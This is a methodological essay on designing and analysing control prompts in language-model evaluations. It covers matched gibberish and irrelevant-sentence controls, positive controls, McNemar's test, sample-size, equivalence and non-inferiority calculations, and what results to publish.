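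Testing whether a model uses a clue requires changing the full input. According to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Srikanth and Rudinger proposed such a test for natural language inference in 2022. For example, the premise "Three men are playing football in the park" contradicts the hypothesis "Nobody is in the park". If the premise becomes "The park is completely empty", the hypothesis follows from it, but a model that relies on the word "nobody" will still answer "contradiction". *Auditing Failure Attribution* makes a similar change to test models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong, moving a clue while leaving the error in place.

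Nor does a chance score prove that a benchmark is sound, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) show in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that only the combination gave away the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
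| C in the premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in the premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs once with every label, so one word alone doesn't help predict the label. If the items contained only these code words, a model that saw just the premise or just the hypothesis would score at chance, but a model that saw both could score 100% without understanding any sentences.

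Something similar happens in real data. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items it had got wrong. Given the word "camera", for instance, the model correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, probably because people in photo captions tend to smile at cameras. This is a reasonable guess about the world rather than an inference from the premise.

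A model may also score at chance only because it is too weak to find the clues. Ovcharov's filtered items seemed free of clues when Claude Haiku 4.5 answered them, but not when GPT-5.6 did. The format of the options offers better protection. On LEXam, a set of law exam questions, models scored at chance when the question was removed, because options such as "i and iii" mean nothing without the statements in the question. Rewriting the wrong options of the Ukrainian items worked less well. It lowered the score without the question to 16.8%, so far below chance that a test-taker could do better than guessing by avoiding the option that looks most likely.

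## How should such a control be designed and analysed?

A researcher might want to know whether the sentence "Rule out the options that cannot be right before you choose" raises a model's accuracy on 1,000 four-option questions because of its meaning. Comparing it with one string of gibberish wouldn't settle this, because a difference in accuracy could come from some peculiarity of that string, and finding no difference could mean only that the test was too small.

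### One slot, several controls

A prompt is easiest to analyse when it has a single slot for the added sentence and everything else, including the answer-format rule, stays the same character for character. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), in which models choose between a certain amount and a gamble, puts each added sentence between the scenario and the options. It uses true but irrelevant sentences to measure the effect of adding any sentence. Other sentences come in opposed versions, one favouring the certain amount and one favouring the gamble. Because both versions appear in the same position, a difference between their results probably comes from their content.

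In the multiple-choice experiment, the slot could hold the following:

| Text in the slot | Number of texts | What it keeps of the real instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | Nothing (gives the total gain) |
| Dots | 1 | Number of tokens, position of the question |
| Random characters | 20 | The same, plus a variety of tokens |
| Irrelevant sentences | 20 | The same, plus fluent English |
| General requests, such as "Read the question and all the options with care" | 20 | The same, plus the form and topic of an instruction |

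If the real instruction outperforms the dots and the random characters but not the general requests, its specific advice probably added little, and any sensible sentence about the task might have worked as well.

The choice of control matters in real data too. Besides the long generic requests in their persuasion study, Labruna and colleagues tried a short one, with and without "Let's think step by step". These are the accuracies in per cent:

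| Model | Short request | Short request, step by step | Long requests | Strategy descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.5 | 58.1 | 57.5 | 60.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 61.2 | 57.4 | 57.6 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 60.0 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.1 | 60.7 | 58.4 | 61.8 |

On Gemma, describing the strategies adds 5.2 points over the long requests but only 1.6 over the short one. On Llama, it adds 3.2 points over the long requests and 7.2 over the short one. A study with only one of these controls could have reported a large or a small effect for either model, depending on which control it used.

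### Matching length, format and effort

The control prompt should be the same length as the real prompt, measured in the tested model's tokens rather than in characters. The researcher should count tokens over the whole prompt, because a tokenizer can merge characters where the slot meets the surrounding text. For random characters, the researcher can draw strings until one gives the right count. A model with a different tokenizer needs its own set of controls.

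Labruna and colleagues matched length and kept the scoring step identical, but other differences remained. The real system text describes the model as an assistant that detects persuasion, while the control's system text, as printed, starts directly with the task. The real method also averages six scores based on different strategies, while the control averages six scores based on rewordings of one request. Averaging different views of a message could help regardless of what the views are.

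Real instructions and controls should also get the same search effort, since picking the best of many prompts raises the score. Labruna and colleagues tried several versions of the strategy prompt and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy for each model, whereas GPT-5 reworded the generic request five times. In the invented experiment, a researcher who picked the real instruction from ten candidates should also pick each control from ten, using questions that are not in the final test. Alternatively, the experiment could skip the search and compare the average real instruction with the average control.

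### Two controls that were not quite neutral

A control text can itself change a model's answers, even when it is explicitly described as meaningless. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models make choices for a described user. When they described the user as risk-seeking, the models also became more likely to pick vivid colours and other bold styles. To check whether this came from the meaning of the description, they replaced it with a code name, ZIV-4, and stated that the code had no behavioural meaning.

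On 94 questions of style, the real label shifted the log-odds of the bolder option by an average of 9.06 across five models, and the code shifted them by 1.59. For choices about risk, the shifts were 15.48 and 1.64. The content effect is therefore large, but the code wasn't neutral, since a shift of 1.59 multiplies the odds by about five. The code may have had this effect because the disclaimer mentions risk and style.

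A second version of this control failed more clearly. In a replication with three other models, the code name stood for an unrelated rule, a preference for options that are listed earlier and have shorter names. It moved answers by −0.80 on a scale from −2 to 2, away from the bold options, while an invented name meaning "risk-seeking" moved them by +0.89. Subtracting the control's shift from the meaningful name's shift would give a content effect of 1.69, nearly double the meaningful name's shift alone. Ren and colleagues avoided this mistake because they had decided beforehand that a neutral control must stay within ±0.10, and they report that this one fell outside that range.

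*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) has a better-matched control but uses it for a narrower purpose. Models read statements about two groups of animals, then chose a teammate from either group. The share of good behaviour was the same in both groups, but one group had twice as many statements, and most choices went to that group. A reminder to compare proportions instead of totals raised the share of choices for the group with fewer statements from 28% to 50% in one model, from 17% to 25% in another and from 11% to 24% in a third.

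Any reminder might have had some effect, so Mai and colleagues also wrote a placeholder reminder of about the same length. It asks the model to consider both groups and give a clear, properly formatted choice with a brief explanation. Unlike the placeholder text in other experiments, it is ordinary English. They used it to check whether length or generic instruction explained the changes they had found inside the models. It produced smaller or less consistent changes than the real reminder. But they don't report how it affected the choices, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 28% to 50% came from the real reminder's content and how much from adding any reminder at all. "Consider both groups" may also be a mild form of the real advice.

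### A text that should change the score

If no text in the slot changes the score, the texts may have no effect on the model, or the experiment may be unable to detect an effect. A positive control, which is a text that should have an effect, helps to distinguish these two cases.

Mai and colleagues give a good example from another task, in which models rate from 1 to 7 how likely it is that two events are connected. GPT-5.2's average rating was 6.24 for the original ambiguous story, 2.55 with evidence against a connection, and 6.98 with direct evidence for one. Because the ratings moved in both directions, the high rating for the ambiguous story isn't just the model answering "6" regardless of the evidence.

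A positive control should have an effect of about the size that the researcher hopes to detect. Telling the model the correct letter might add 40 points, but an experiment that detects a gain that large may still miss one of 3 points. A sentence that names one wrong option, such as "Option B is not the answer", is a better choice. A model that knows half of the answers and guesses the rest would score 62.5% without this hint and 66.7% with it. If the experiment misses that gain, a null result for the real instruction is weak evidence that the instruction has no effect.

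### Questions won and lost

The analysis should compare the two prompts question by question. Here are two invented results with identical scores, 63% for the real instruction and 61% for the control:

| Result | Both right | Only real instruction right | Only control right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 520 | 110 | 90 | 280 |
| B | 600 | 30 | 10 | 360 |

Questions that both prompts get right, or both get wrong, carry no information about which prompt is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other two columns. If the real instruction wins $b$ questions and loses $c$, the test statistic, in the version used by *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), is

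$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Result A gives $19^2/200 \approx 1.8$ and result B gives $19^2/40 \approx 9.0$, so only B is significant. The standard error of the 2-point difference is 1.4 points in A and 0.6 in B. Treating the two scores as independent would give 2.2 points in both cases, so a reader can't judge such a gap from the published accuracies alone.

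The won and lost questions can also show whether the real instruction improved the answers or only made them readable. Xu and Chen split gains in this way, according to which of the two set-ups gave a readable answer. Suppose that in result A, 35 of the 110 questions won had no readable answer under the control, and 5 of the 90 lost had none under the real instruction:

| Questions | Won | Lost | Net |
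|---|---|---|---|
| Readable only with the real instruction | 35 | 0 | +35 |
| Readable only with the control | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Readable with both | 75 | 85 | −10 |
| All | 110 | 90 | +20 |

The real instruction gets 20 more questions right than the control overall, but 10 fewer among the questions where both answers could be parsed. This split is more informative than each prompt's accuracy among its parsed answers, because the third row compares the two prompts on the same questions.

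### How many questions?

Before running anything, the researcher should work out how many questions the test needs. Suppose the smallest difference that matters is 3 points ($\delta = 0.03$) and one answer in five changes between right and wrong when the prompt changes ($d = 0.20$). The researcher wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the true difference is 3 points. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for the power:

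$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.1991}{0.0009} \approx 1{,}740$$

So the experiment needs about 1,700 questions. With 1,000, it would detect a 3-point difference only 57% of the time, and it would reach 80% power only for a difference of about 4 points. The number of questions needed depends heavily on the share of answers that change. If only 4% change, as in result B, about 340 questions are enough.

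This is a special case of Miller's paired formula. Miller's own example needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference because it assumes less variable scores. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, describes Miller's formula as one for unpaired comparisons, but the formula does account for how strongly the two scores vary together. Kotawala also warns that many common sample-size calculators return the number of questions for one of two independent groups, and that adjusting this number for pairing gives about half of what a paired test needs. In one example, it gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028.

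Even large benchmarks can be too small to reliably detect the gaps between closely ranked models. Kotawala compared neighbouring pairs among the ten highest-ranked models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. For four of the nine pairs, the benchmark was too small to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. The number rose to six after accounting for the similarity between questions from the same subject.

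A researcher with only 1,000 questions can still gain precision by collecting several answers to each. Some answers change between two prompts only because the model samples its words at random, and running the identical prompt twice measures how often this happens. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If 10% of answers change between right and wrong from one run to the next, random sampling accounts for about half of the 20% in the example. Averaging ten answers per question and prompt then reduces the variance from 0.20 to about 0.11, and 960 questions are enough.

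This can be worthwhile, since *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that random variation in the answers is typically larger than the variation due to the choice of questions. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable word, is not a good substitute. Miller points out that it changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more between questions.

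Repeating a question is no substitute for adding new ones, however. Tests of honesty or flattery sometimes use a handful of scenarios and run each one many times. This gives a precise score for those scenarios but doesn't show whether a prompt would have the same effect in others. Questions that share a passage cause a similar problem. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on one reading test.

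### "No significant difference" is not "no difference"

Result A was not significant, but the 95% interval for the difference between the real instruction and the control runs from −0.8 to +4.8 points. The meaning of the instruction may have had no effect, or it may have added more than the 3 points the researcher was looking for. Many papers would nevertheless report that the two performed equally well.

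To support a claim of equality, the researcher needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the data, the researcher fixes a margin, here 3 points in either direction. The test must reject two possibilities, that the real instruction is at least 3 points better and that it is at least 3 points worse. It rejects both if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because each of the two one-sided tests has a 5% error rate.) In result A the interval runs from −0.3 to +4.3, so the test does not show equivalence. The experiment found neither a difference nor equivalence, and the researcher should report it as inconclusive.

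If the true difference is zero and 20% of answers change as before, 80% power requires

$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2 \times 0.20}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}900$$

A true difference of 1 point raises the number of questions needed to about 3,100, because the true difference is then closer to the margin. With 1,000 questions and no true difference, the test would succeed only 37% of the time.

A researcher who cares only whether the control does at least as well as the real instruction can use a non-inferiority test. This test rejects only one of the two possibilities, that the control is worse by more than a set margin, and needs about 1,400 questions. Xu and Chen used tests of this kind, with margins fixed in advance, to check whether switching off a model's reasoning did as well as more elaborate set-ups.

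The margin also has to be small compared with the gain under study. If the real instruction beats an empty slot by 4 points, a control shown to be within 3 points of the real instruction might reproduce only 1 point of that gain. A difference can also be statistically significant but negligible. With 10,000 questions, a 1-point lead has a 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.9, which excludes zero but lies well inside a 3-point margin.

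Using several controls means running several tests, and whether these need a correction for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. If the researcher requires the real instruction to beat every kind of control before claiming that meaning matters, each test can use the 5% level. If one significant result out of four would be enough, the chance of a false positive at that level is as high as 19% when the tests are independent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, reports that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in one public ranking were not significant after correction.

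### One control text or twenty?

All of these calculations compare the real instruction with one particular control text. The researcher usually wants to know about random characters or irrelevant sentences in general, and another text of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true scores across texts of one kind, and the experiment uses $m$ of them, the standard error of the content effect is roughly

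$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{n} + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

With 1,000 questions, the first term alone gives a standard error of 1.4 points. If $\tau$ is 3 points, the total standard error is 3.3 points with one control text and 1.6 with twenty. To detect a 3-point content effect with 80% power, the experiment would need about 2,900 questions with twenty texts or 1,900 with a hundred. With seven texts or fewer, no number of questions would be enough, because adding questions reduces only the first term.

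A program can easily draw a new string of random characters for every question, so that the experiment has as many texts as questions and the second term almost disappears. This design can't show whether some strings have unusual effects, so it is useful to run a few of them on the whole test as well. Irrelevant sentences take more work, but using twenty of them, each assigned at random to fifty questions, requires no more model runs than using one sentence throughout.

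If every control text is used with every question, the analysis must not treat the 20,000 results as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses resampling to handle a similar problem, in which each question has several paraphrases. A program repeatedly draws a new set of questions from the original ones, keeping all the paraphrases of a question together, and measures how much the result varies. Here the program should resample the control texts as well as the questions.

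The same reasoning applies to the real instruction. A study needs to test several wordings to support a general claim about telling a model to rule out options, because results from one wording support only a claim about that wording.

### What to report

Researchers should publish all control texts, or the program and random seed that generated them, and report how many candidates they tried and rejected. They should also include at least one complete prompt per condition, exactly as the model received it. A complete prompt would have shown whether the default instruction was still present when Shao and colleagues used placeholder Latin. Complete prompts can also expose errors that repeating the experiment would miss. In the search that Xu and Chen examined, the software sent the model the correct answer to each question as if it were an earlier reply. Rerunning the experiment on new questions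 could not reveal this, because the software sent those answers too.

Researchers should report the parse rate for each condition separately, along with the output limit and the share of responses that reached it. For example, when Mai and colleagues also tried to reduce the models' bias by changing their internal states, the strongest setting brought the average rating of connected events down to 4.06, almost exactly the neutral value of 4, but made 32 of 100 responses invalid. They chose a weaker setting, which left 3 invalid.

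For multiple-choice tests, researchers should also report how often the model gave each answer. Xu and Chen found two prompt set-ups that raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 34 points, to about 54%. Always giving the most common correct answer would have scored 53.9%. On one of the tasks, the model had answered "Yes" at least 94% of the time.

The most useful data to release are the results for each question, with the condition, the control text, the full response, the extracted answer and whether it was right. Anyone can then count the questions won and lost, choose a different margin or try another extraction rule. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* releases the raw scores for every item and all 19 models, so readers can recompute each figure without running a model. Ren and colleagues release stored scores and a script that prints each recomputed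 number next to the published one. They leave out the raw responses to save space, so others can check the arithmetic but not how the program extracted answers from the responses.
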